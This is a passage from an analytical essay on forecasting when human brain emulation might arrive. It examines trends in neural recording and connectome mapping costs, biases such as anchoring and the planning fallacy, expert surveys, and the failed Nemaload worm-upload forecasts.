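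At 3.6 years per doubling, the wait falls from 220 years to 107, and it falls further if progress keeps speeding up. The published error margins don't cover this difference. A margin of 0.4 years on the original doubling time changes the 220-year estimate by only 12 years in either direction, but fitting a different curve to much the same historical data cuts it by about half.

The trend has held so far. Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio reports that recordings of hundreds to thousands are now routine. But at the original pace, 15 years covers only about two of the 30 doublings.

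Kording wanted the trend to be broken. In an article reposted as KNI's *BRAIN Initiative High Fidelity Brain Computer Interface*, he said that at this pace everyone would be dead before anyone could record even part of a mouse brain. Alipasha Vaziri of Rockefeller University has since used a different method, imaging, to record more than a million neurons across a mouse's cortex at once, according to Borthwick's *One Million Brain Cells and Counting*.

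Starting from a million neurons leaves only 16.4 doublings, which would take 121 years at the original pace. But that calculation applies the rate of progress in electrodes to the latest result from imaging, which has improved much faster. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* uses recordings made since 1990 to estimate a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings to 86 billion | Years |
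|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, electrodes | 7.4 years | 29.7 | 220 |
| 1,000 neurons, electrodes | 5.2 years | 26.4 | 137 |
| 1 million neurons, imaging | 7.4 years | 16.4 | 121 |
| 1 million neurons, imaging | 1.6 years | 16.4 | 26 |

The 26 years in the last row are not comparable with the 220 in the first. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that "recording" a given number of neurons has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. Calcium imaging, for instance, usually can't resolve the individual spikes that electrodes pick up. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) say that imaging gives up some signal quality or depth to record more neurons. Even for the mouse, they expected it to take between two decades and a century to record the whole brain at the level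 of single neurons.

Measurements per second reflect both how many cells are recorded and how often each is sampled. According to Schons, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, while imaging now covers a million cells about 20 times a second. The rate has therefore risen from 1,000 measurements a second to 20 million, doubling every 2.8 years. Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17.2 trillion a second. At that rate of growth, reaching this figure would take another 19.7 doublings, or about 55 years, assuming that researchers also find a way to see deep into a human brain.

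None of these extrapolations includes a physical limit. Electrodes displace tissue, and the glowing proteins used in imaging fade and can be toxic. On the other hand, a new method could make the old trend irrelevant. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) discusses a molecular "ticker tape" that would record a neuron's activity in the sequence of a long molecule. Forecasters could not predict when that might work from past electrode counts.

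The figure of 220 years also assumes that emulation requires recording every neuron in a human brain. If researchers can measure samples of each cell type and infer the rest from structure, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes, emulation would not depend on the recording trend. Otherwise, even 220 years may be too short, because the trend could reach a physical limit long before it reaches 86 billion neurons.

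### What a map of a human brain would cost

Mapping needs less improvement. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. A human connectome would cost $1.4 quadrillion at the worm price and $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price.

This 165-fold fall took nearly four decades, so the cost halved about every 5.3 years, which is no faster than the recent growth in electrode recordings. The two estimates differ because the amount of improvement still needed differs. Cutting the cost from $8.6 trillion to $10 billion would take about ten more halvings, or 52 years at the past pace.

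Estimates based on cost per neuron understate the cost of large brains, because laboratories also have to image and trace the tissue between cell bodies. A human brain contains about 19 times as much tissue per neuron as a zebrafish larva's. If cost rises with volume instead, extrapolating from the zebrafish figure gives about $160 trillion for a human brain, more than the world's annual economic output.

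*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also scales by volume, but starts from Wellcome's 2023 cost estimate for the mouse and arrives at $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human. Imaging the human brain within a decade would take about 50,000 electron microscopes, but most of the money would go to people checking the software's work, which accounts for more than 97% of the mouse budget.

Newer methods are mainly meant to eliminate that checking. Schons now expects a mouse connectome to cost $100 million, which would imply roughly $290 billion for a human if cost scaled with brain volume. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a lower mouse estimate, $7 million after an initial investment of $10 million, and suggests that a human map could be feasible in less than ten years for less than $1 billion. This depends on getting the labels that mark individual neurons into even their thinnest branches, so that software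 can match up the pieces without human help. Researchers had not shown that this would work at the necessary scale.

The survey's highest and lowest cost figures for a human brain differ by a factor of about 59,000. At the historical pace, costs would take 84 years to fall that far. So whether a human map takes years or most of a century depends more on whether one particular method works than on the past trend.

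### The step without a trend

Even with faster computers and a cheap human connectome, modelers would still not know which biological details an emulation needs or how to infer a neuron's function from its structure. A synapse's size is some guide to its strength, but according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the relationship varies considerably, and researchers have not established it for the vast majority of cell types.

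Nobody has a graph of progress on either problem, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggested an experiment that could supply one. Researchers would scan a piece of nervous system whose workings they already knew, try to deduce those workings from the images, and count how often they were right. If several laboratories repeated this over the years with different cell types, forecasters would have a success rate to extrapolate. The first few results might also show whether the problem is getting easier or each new cell type is as hard as the last.

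Some missing steps are easier to allow for than others. Researchers know that human checking makes maps expensive, and they can measure the hours it takes. They also know that they have to learn to infer function from structure, although they can't say how long that will take. But a list of components can leave out something that nobody has thought of, or whose importance nobody has recognized. A plan based on Kaufman's 2011 discussion of the worm, for instance, would have left out the chemical signals outside the synapses that Randi and colleagues later found to matter.

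Emulation can't arrive until its slowest component is ready, so an overlooked requirement can delay it but never bring it forward. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 40% chance of emulation by 2064 from all of Sandberg's runs, but also thinks there is a 40% chance that some unlisted requirement will still be unmet then. If the two are independent, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls to 24%. An unexpected invention can bring emulation forward only if it speeds up the slowest component. In the 35% of Sandberg's runs in which neuroscience comes last, cheaper scanning or computing alone would not change the date.

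## Dates given without a model, and the biases behind them

Most people who say that human emulation is centuries away give no roadmap, trend or formula. In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, a user called Logos01 suggested that Kaufman had chosen an arbitrarily distant date because he could see no direct route from current research to a human upload. Logos01 admitted that this was guesswork.

Failing to see a route to emulation is good evidence that it won't arrive in the next few years, because if it were that close, researchers would be working on the last few problems and could name them. But failing to see a route is hardly any evidence about whether emulation will take 80 years or 400. A forecaster who turns "I can't see how" into "hundreds of years" has picked a later date than the evidence requires, even if that date turns out to be right.

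Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related argument about artificial intelligence in 2007. An AI researcher had once told him that human-level AI was five hundred years away, and Yudkowsky doubted that the researcher had calculated the number. He suspected that people who give such dates are reporting how hard the problem feels. They would all mark "extremely hard" on a scale with a maximum, but years have no maximum, so one person says 50 and another says 500 to express the same feeling. Yudkowsky thought that other people might be reporting how much they liked the idea, with smaller numbers meaning more enthusiasm.

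A simple test could distinguish the two explanations. If Logos01 is right, showing forecasters a plausible route to emulation should make their dates earlier. If Yudkowsky is right, giving them all the same reference point, such as a date for the first commercial fusion plant, should be enough to bring their answers closer together.

### Dollars and years as scales without a top

Yudkowsky's evidence was an experiment on punitive damages, which American juries award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, found that people largely agreed on how badly a company had behaved and how severely it deserved punishment, but the dollar amounts they awarded varied much more.

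For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. (Yudkowsky gives the number as 867.) Each person read short descriptions of ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how severely the company should be punished, on the same scale, and a third set the punitive damages in dollars.

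If people agree, their answers should depend mainly on the case they are judging. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) report how much of the variance in answers was explained by the case. They also repeated the calculation after converting each person's answers into a ranking of the cases.

| Question | Raw answers | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous was the behavior? | 29% | 42% |
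| How severely should the company be punished? | 49% | 58% |
| How many dollars should it pay? | 6% | 51% |

Knowing the case therefore barely helped predict a dollar award, but it helped a lot in predicting whether someone would award more in that case than in another. Taking the logarithm of the dollar amounts, which reduces the influence of very large awards, raised the 6% to 42%.

Psychologists who study perception had seen this pattern before. When they ask people to rate the loudness of sounds with any number they like, they usually set a starting point, called a modulus, such as 10 for the first sound. Without a modulus, people make up their own. One listener might call a sound 200 and another 10. If the first then rates a louder sound at 500, the second will probably say about 25. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, even though their numbers differ by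 a factor of about 20.

Combining the answers of a dozen people didn't solve the problem. Sunstein and colleagues simulated juries by drawing twelve random answers to each case and taking the median as the verdict. When they repeated the process with new juries, the punishment ratings from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.89, but the dollar awards had a correlation of only 0.42. In one case, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. With thirty people per jury, the correlation for dollar awards rose to 0.80.

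One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the differences might be meaningful, since people could disagree, for example, about how large a payment would deter a company. Kahneman and colleagues report that a person's average award did not correlate significantly with demographic traits or with the importance the person gave to features of the cases, such as malice. This supports Yudkowsky, though Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't say how much of the variation was arbitrary.

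Forecasts in years, like dollar awards, use a scale that starts at zero, has no upper limit, and comes with no reference point. So we should expect dates to vary widely, with a few extremely late ones, even among people who agree about how hard emulation is. Their rankings of milestones should be more reliable. If most neuroscientists think a mouse emulation will take longer than a map of a human brain, that is worth knowing even if their dates are far apart.

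Two differences limit the comparison. Unlike a damages award, a forecast can be right or wrong, so someone with relevant knowledge can do better than someone without it. Jurors also mostly agreed about the punishment, while neuroscientists disagree about the science. If neuroscientists' dates follow from their beliefs about how much biological detail an emulation needs, those dates express more than a feeling.

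Kaufman, unlike Yudkowsky's AI researcher, had a calculation. It used the worm's 35 years as a modulus, or reference value, so Kaufman had to judge only how much harder a human would be to emulate and how much faster the work would go. Experiments on perception suggest that people judge ratios fairly well, but listeners in those experiments have heard both sounds, whereas nobody has emulated either a worm or a human. The calculation therefore reduced the arbitrary inputs to two but did not eliminate them.

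### Dates from neuroscientists

In a 2015 *New York Times* op-ed, the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller of Columbia University estimated "centuries," which he called a "wild guess." The excerpts in BioEdge's *Mind the gap* show that he was dating only a complete wiring map of a human-sized brain. He thought the technology to upload a person from a preserved brain might be thousands or even millions of years away, but BioEdge summarized the op-ed as saying that uploading could take centuries. Miller gave no derivation. He gave a distant date and said in the same passage that nobody had a realistic estimate even for the map, which is close to what Logos01 described.

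Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist at Georgia Tech who studies perception, is more optimistic about mapping. In Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes that a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades. Yet he "would be shocked" if mind uploading worked within a hundred years. He thinks it might work within two hundred.

Rahnev gives reasons but no calculation. He lists several difficulties: an uploaded mind would need extremely accurate simulated senses, neurons constantly adjust how they work, and nobody knows how much detail a model needs. But he also expects computing to improve quickly and billionaires to pay for research that might let them live forever. These reasons are sensible, but they would fit a forecast of 80 years or 500 equally well. His statement that it "might happen in 200" is also too vague to score, because it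 could mean a chance of 20% or 60%.

In May 2026 an article from the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, described human emulation as likely "a few decades away." The article quotes Anton Arkhipov, a neuroscientist at the institute, on how much better researchers now understand the genes and electrical properties of single cells. But the date is the article's own summary of what scientists believe and doesn't appear in his quoted remarks. The article describes the main obstacles, including the need for a data center's worth of computing and an unprecedented amount of money, but doesn't derive the date from them.

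The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues is better evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe than the opinions of three experts. Between August and October 2024, they emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people who had presented at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Of those they reached, 33 of 273 memory researchers (about 12%) and 279 of 3,830 presenters (about 7%) responded. Only 230 people finished the survey. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so enthusiasts for uploading were less likely to be overrepresented.

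Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues required an emulation to share the brain's internal causal structure and to behave indistinguishably from the original. They asked by which year one would have existed for at least one worm, mouse and human. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. These are the median answers:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
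|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The range in each row shows how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. For a human emulation, the range is about 51 to 176 years after the survey, a factor of about 3.5. The illustrative calculation with Kaufman's inputs gave a range of 48 to 2,560 years. A typical neuroscientist therefore claimed to know the date far more precisely than that calculation would justify, although respondents couldn't choose a date after 2200.

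The survey doesn't show how respondents arrived at their dates. Some may have considered the science carefully, and others may have picked a year that felt right. Respondents left hundreds of comments, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have not yet analyzed systematically. In some, they called their answers about how brains store memories "wild speculation."

The survey's median year for a human is 2125, and Rahnev would be shocked to see uploading work within a hundred years, which is also by 2125. Either he is much more pessimistic than a typical respondent, or he was thinking of something harder. He was writing about a conscious person living in a computer, while the survey's definition required only the right structure and behavior.

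### How wording changes the date

Forecasts can be hard to compare because people define "emulation" differently. According to the Allen Institute article, scientists think full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly are possible in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. In the survey, the median respondent gave 2045 as the date by which even a worm emulation was as likely as not. Differences in optimism or recent progress could explain some of this gap. But some may also come from the definitions, since the minimal standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report the article describes, is much lower than the survey's.

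Surveys of AI researchers show how much wording alone can matter. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had presented at top AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Respondents asked when machines would outperform humans at every task gave a median of 2047, while those asked about the full automation of labor gave a median of 2116, 69 years later. They answered in 2023, before much of AI's recent progress, so neither date is a good guide to what researchers expect now, but the gap still shows the effect of wording.

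An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines are better at every task they should be able to do every job. People answering the second question may have given later dates because they had first estimated dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and so thought of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that the second date is later because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. This is less likely, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

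The gap was even larger in the previous year's survey, when the medians were 2060 and 2164. In the next survey, the first median was 13 years earlier and the second was 48 years earlier, so a researcher tracking only the second question would have seen a much larger change of opinion than one tracking only the first.

A later panel shows how hard it is to compare dates across surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The definition covered only occupations that are mostly non-physical, required AI to outperform top professionals on 90% of their tasks, and allowed it to cost up to five times as much as a human. Such a system should arrive before machines that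 are better than people at everything, yet the panel's date is three years later than the earlier survey's date of 2047 for those machines. The two surveys had different experts, and the panel had to predict when its members would agree, so wording may not be the only reason the dates differ.

If emulation questions work the same way, a forecaster asked about "uploading a person" might give a much later date than one asked about "emulating a human brain," because the word "person" brings to mind memories, senses and a life. For someone who already expects a wait of centuries, the more personal wording would probably push the date later still. We can't estimate the effect on Kaufman because nobody in the 2011 exchange used a single definition consistently enough.

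The way a forecasting question is asked can change the date it produces. In earlier work on AI forecasts, Grace and colleagues found that people's answers consistently implied later dates when they were asked for the probability of an event by a certain year than when they were asked for the year at which it reached a certain probability. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for the year, so their respondents might have given human emulation less than a 50% chance by 2125 if asked about that year directly.

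Other answers in their survey support the same conclusion. Assuming that "Never" counts as later than any date, at least half of the respondents must have been at least 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Yet the median respondent gave only a 62% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's memories, even with recordings from that same animal. It is hard to see how someone could be 90% sure that people will do something but only 62% sure that it is possible. Some respondents may have used a looser standard for the dates, and others may have picked a late year only because the question asked for one.

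The form in which people give their answers can greatly change their estimates of small probabilities. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online forum post, the same institute once asked people about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the probabilities of some other events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The difference can't be due to the form alone, because only the second group saw examples, which probably acted as a modulus, or reference value.

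Someone who thinks emulation is hundreds of years away might, if asked for the percentage chance that it arrives within twenty years, say 1% or 2% simply because those are the smallest percentages people commonly use. Asking for a percentage would probably make such a forecaster sound more optimistic about the near future, but the answer would tell us little about their median date.

### Long waits and abstract thinking

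People respond weakly to large quantities that they can't picture. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Desvousges and others, who told people that birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much they would pay for nets to prevent it. On average, people offered $80 when told that 2,000 birds a year were dying, $78 when told 20,000, and $88 when told 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people imagined one exhausted bird covered in oil and chose an amount based on how that image made them feel. A wait of 400 years may call up the same vague picture of a distant future as a wait of 150.

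Research on how people perceive time supports this, though only for periods of months and years, not centuries. In 2009 Gal Zauberman and colleagues asked people to mark how long various future periods felt on a line from "very short" to "very long." The felt length grew much more slowly than the actual length. Some of this compression may have occurred because the line had an end.

Compression would magnify differences between forecasters who turn a feeling of distance into a date. Suppose felt distance grows with the square root of the number of years. If emulation feels twice as distant to one forecaster as to another, the first would give a date four times as far away, such as 400 years instead of 100. If felt distance grows with the cube root, as perceived loudness roughly does with the strength of a sound, the date would be eight times as far away. Nobody knows the right curve for waits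 of centuries. The effect would spread forecasts out and raise their average by producing some very late dates, but there is no particular reason to think it would move the median.

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think of distant events in abstract terms, such as why anyone would do something, and of near events in concrete terms, such as how to do it. Someone who thinks of emulation as "copying a mind" may overlook the work of slicing tissue, tracing branches and measuring cells, and so give too early a date. But Liberman and colleagues found that people who considered why someone would do an activity expected it to happen later than people who considered how, so thinking of emulation abstractly would also make it seem further away. The theory therefore doesn't show whether an estimate of centuries should be raised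 or lowered.

The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it once seemed. In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. In 2022 Maier and colleagues adjusted the literature for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the evidence and the size of the effects. Using the theory to correct an emulation forecast by any number of years would be unwise.

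### Anchors and round numbers

There is much firmer evidence for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward whatever number a person has just considered. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wilson and others asked people to write down the last four digits of their Social Security number, say whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that number, and then estimate how many it listed. People with higher numbers gave higher estimates, although the numbers obviously had nothing to do with doctors.

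According to Kahneman and colleagues, anchoring requires only that people are unsure of the answer and that something leads them to consider a number as a possible answer. Forecasts of emulation easily meet both conditions. Sunstein and colleagues add that people less confident in their judgments are more susceptible, so a forecaster who sees no route to emulation should be especially easy to anchor.

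The direction of the bias depends on the anchor. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will be able to upload their brains by 2045 should pull other forecasts earlier. But Miller set out to refute that prediction in 2015 and still guessed that a map alone would take "centuries," so the pull can't have been overwhelming. A list of answer options can also be an anchor. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues offered eight dates before 2100 and three after it, which respondents could reasonably have taken as a hint that most sensible answers lay in this century. That would have pulled people who expected a wait of centuries toward earlier dates.

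A comparison can weaken an anchor. Kahneman and colleagues asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a business fraud, for a child's serious injury from a faulty safety cap, or for both. The researchers told them that a court had already awarded compensation of $10 million for the fraud and $500,000 for the injury. People who saw only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury, possibly because the compensation acted as an anchor. Among those who saw both, the medians were $500,000 for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. A forecaster could similarly estimate dates for a human emulation, a mouse emulation and a complete map of a human brain, then check whether the three dates make sense together.

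Round numbers also make these estimates imprecise. Someone who estimates in whole centuries can't distinguish 130 years from 170, and "hundreds of years" covers everything from 200 to 900. Rounding by itself is as likely to make a date too early as too late.

Kaufman's calculation may show both effects. The post had already said "probably hundreds of years" when a reader asked for the reasoning, and the two totals Kaufman then produced, 350 and 250, both fit that phrase. The difficulty ratio and the speed-up were also powers of ten, so starting from 35 years for the worm, the formula can give 35, 350 or 3,500 years, but nothing in between. A factor of ten in either guess therefore determined whether the forecast came out in decades or centuries. Kaufman might have chosen the same inputs without publishing an estimate first, but a forecaster who wants to rule out anchoring should write down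 the inputs before calculating the date.

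## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The best-documented forecast in the field of brain emulation came from Dalrymple, who planned to build the emulation he was predicting. When Kaufman's post appeared in 2011, Dalrymple replied that he expected to finish uploading the worm in two or three years. The LessWrong user gwern asked him for statements precise enough to register on PredictionBook, a website where people log forecasts and later mark them right or wrong. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist on June 8, 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist on January 1, 2020, but none existed on either date.

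### A worm in three years

For his project, Nemaload, Dalrymple planned to engineer worms whose neurons would glow when active and could be switched on with light. An automated microscope would activate one neuron and record how the others responded, and a statistical model would use the result to choose which neuron to activate next. Over thousands of rounds, the model was supposed to learn how the whole network behaves. Worms are nearly identical genetically, which helped. Their round bodies bend light like a lens, but Dalrymple thought optics and software could correct for that.

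JoshuaZ, another LessWrong user, objected that 99.8% left too little room for accidents. A 2% chance per century of a disaster that disrupts civilization would alone give about a 0.2% chance of failure over eight years, and much smaller events could also stop a research project. Dalrymple answered that he gave 0.04% to anything that disrupted neuroscience, from a crisis in the field to the collapse of civilization, and 0.16% to the worm being so hard that it took eight years. These add up to 0.2%, so he left nothing for running out of money or moving on to other work.

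He gave a 24% chance of no simulation by June 2014 and a 0.2% chance of none by 2020. These figures also implied that missing the first date should have lowered his confidence in success by 2020 only from 99.8% to about 99.2%.

The most accurate forecast in the thread came from a user called shminux, who gave a 90% chance that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015. Shminux based this on how doctoral students usually fare, not on worm biology. They tend to be wildly optimistic in their first year or two, shminux wrote, so Dalrymple would probably graduate after five or six years with something far from his original goal. But shminux hoped to be wrong, since Dalrymple was not an average student. According to 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple On Project NEMALOAD* (2013), he had started graduate school at MIT at 14.

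Nobody agreed on what "complete" or "functional" meant. When gwern raised the problem, Dalrymple replied that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, takes months to turn even a fairly clear goal into an objective test. He didn't think it worth the effort, because he would know success when he saw it. The lack of a definition could have caused a dispute, but both forecasts failed under any reasonable definition, and users of PredictionBook marked them wrong. Three weeks before the first deadline, Nature's *Video reveals entire organism's neurons at work* (2014) reported that researchers had imaged the worm's whole nervous system in action, but this was not a simulation. By the end of the year a news site was claiming that a worm had been uploaded, but the "uploaded" worm was a simple robot.

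### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score for a forecast like this is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple: simulation by June 2014 | 76% | 0.58 |
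| Dalrymple: simulation by January 2020 | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| shminux: no emulation by 2015 | 90% | 0.01 |

The first miss by itself is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, because things with a 76% chance fail to happen about a quarter of the time. The second is much worse, by more than the Brier score suggests. A forecast of 99% would have scored 0.98, which is nearly the same, but it implies odds of 99 to 1, whereas 99.8% implies 499 to 1. One commenter asked to bet at those odds. Dalrymple should have been willing to risk $499 to win $1 if he meant the number literally.

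A single failed forecast made with 99.8% confidence can tell us a lot about the forecaster. Suppose we start out 90% sure that Dalrymple's near-certain forecasts come true 99.8% of the time, and give a 10% chance that they come true only 80% of the time. After one miss, the probability that they come true only 80% of the time rises to 92%. The two forecasts shouldn't count as separate failures, though, because they concerned the same project and failed for much the same reasons.

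### What stopped Nemaload

Dalrymple later estimated that finishing Nemaload would have cost about $1 million. He raised roughly $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, who then lost interest. He took leave from his doctoral program at Harvard in 2012 to work on the project independently, with a grant from Thiel's foundation.

Asterisk gives 2012 as the end of the project, probably mistaking that move for the end. OpenWorm's history of worm simulation dates Nemaload from September 2011 to October 2013, and 33rd Square still described it as active in February 2013. By June 2014, the month of his first deadline, Dalrymple was working for Twitter.

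Dalrymple admitted in 2021 that he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. But he thought his bigger mistake was assuming that other people would continue it. By his account, people did very little work toward uploading a worm from 2014 through 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate intern in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into it for a month, and Dalrymple guessed that this made up 3–8% of the world's effort. If so, everyone together spent about one to six person-years on the problem in those four years.

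His explanation was that the project would have been bad for an academic's career. A young researcher does best with a project that needs an advance in only one specialty, gives a publishable result if that advance succeeds, and has some plausible link to curing a disease. Nemaload needed advances in at least six areas, including genetic engineering, optics, computer vision and automated experimental design. Partial success would have been hard to publish. Dalrymple joked that a recording of half the neurons might reveal whether a worm was looking for food, which could also be learned by watching the worm. Even complete success would mainly have confirmed that the nervous system stores learned behavior, which most neuroscientists already believe. The project's link to curing disease was also weak, because researchers studying a disease such as Alzheimer's would choose mice over worms.

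Dalrymple moved on to other work. Posting as Davidad, he wrote that he still wished more neuroscientists were trying to understand the worm's whole nervous system, but that he now preferred to focus on work closer to AI safety.

Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. In 2023 Randi and colleagues did much of what Dalrymple had planned, and there is still no emulation of the worm. A fully funded Nemaload would probably have had the same difficulty with signals that travel outside the synapses. The project might have solved that problem by 2020, but a probability of 99.8% was much too high, even with guaranteed funding.

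A forecast of how long a problem will take is therefore also a forecast of how hard people will work on it. The probability of success by some date is the probability that enough people keep working, multiplied by the probability that they succeed given that effort. Suppose Dalrymple had given a 90% chance that a sustained effort would upload a worm by 2020, and a 40% chance that anyone would sustain one. Ignoring the small chance of success without such an effort, his forecast should have been 36%. Kaufman's estimate for humans also depends on effort, since it assumes that a worm upload will attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. But the number of people working on a problem can also fall almost to zero, as Nemaload shows.

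### The planning fallacy

Dalrymple conceded during the exchange that his estimate was probably an example of the planning fallacy, and added that knowing about the fallacy doesn't make it go away. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) defines it as being confident that your own project will go as planned, even though you know that most similar projects have run late.

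In their first study, the researchers asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only about 30% of all 37 students met their best estimate. Fewer than half met even the date they had given assuming that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

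In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary schoolwork. On average, they were 74% confident that they would finish by the predicted time, but only 37% did. Their confidence suggests that they weren't just reporting dates they hoped for.

In a later experiment by the same group, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. According to Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy*, 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. If Dalrymple was no better calibrated than these students, his 76% for 2014 should have been about 19%, and his 99.8% for 2020 should have been about half. One LessWrong commenter had suggested that he subtract 10 to 15 percentage points to correct for the planning fallacy, which would still have left at least 61% for 2014 and 85% for 2020.

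The students' thoughts help explain the bias. Buehler and colleagues asked some of them to think aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of what they said was about their plans, 3% about problems that might come up, and 7% about their past experience. When students recalled an earlier project that had run late, they tended to blame something temporary or specific to that project. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience to the new prediction.

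Dalrymple introduced his plan by acknowledging that many people had failed at the same thing. He explained that they had relied on the connectome, while he could now use light to control living neurons. This was a good reason to expect more progress than before, but three earlier projects had set out to simulate the whole worm or its responses, and none had produced a complete, realistic model. A crude rule for estimating the chance of success after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes in three attempts, this gives 1/5, or 20%. A forecaster could reasonably have raised that estimate because of better technology, but hardly to 99.8%.

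The planning fallacy is not universal. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, describes a set of projects that showed little or no sign of it. The fallacy also concerns people's predictions about their own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when students would finish their projects, the observers predicted later dates than the actual ones. Dalrymple was trying to achieve brain emulation and Kaufman was an observer, so their roles may explain part of the gap between Dalrymple's "two or three years" and Kaufman's "hundreds of years". We can't use these experiments to correct either estimate, though, because the students' projects lasted weeks and most were finished.

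Even famous planning disasters overran their schedules by a smaller factor than Nemaload. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish in early 1963, but it opened in 1973, after about 2.7 times as long as planned. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long. Dalrymple allowed two or three years for the worm, and the goal is still unmet after fifteen, already at least five times as long, with no end date. People were committed to finishing the opera house and most of the theses, but research often lacks that commitment, so a forecaster who only adds a margin for delay ignores the chance that everyone will stop working on it.

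### Forecasts over ten to thirty years

The studies of technology forecasts cover longer periods than the students' projects and don't show the same consistent optimism. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared a large collection of forecasts with what happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect an invention too late as too early. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

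This record is discouraging for emulation forecasts. Experts' predictions that human emulation will arrive someday may deserve more trust than their predictions of when. The quantitative methods that are best at predicting dates need a trend to extrapolate. Computing power has one, but the ability to infer how a neuron works from its structure does not.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Luke Muehlhauser examined the book's record for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), drawing on an earlier assessment by Richard Albright. A panel that Albright consulted judged about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communication to be good and timely, but fewer than half of those in every other field.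 Albright attributed the success in computing to steady trends in cost and performance.

But a list like Kahn and Wiener's makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were, because it contains only inventions they expected. An invention they thought was centuries away wouldn't be on the list, even if it arrived in 1985.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) later looked for general evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found that we can learn very little from most past exercises, because many forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the government agency that measured the relevant quantity stops doing so.

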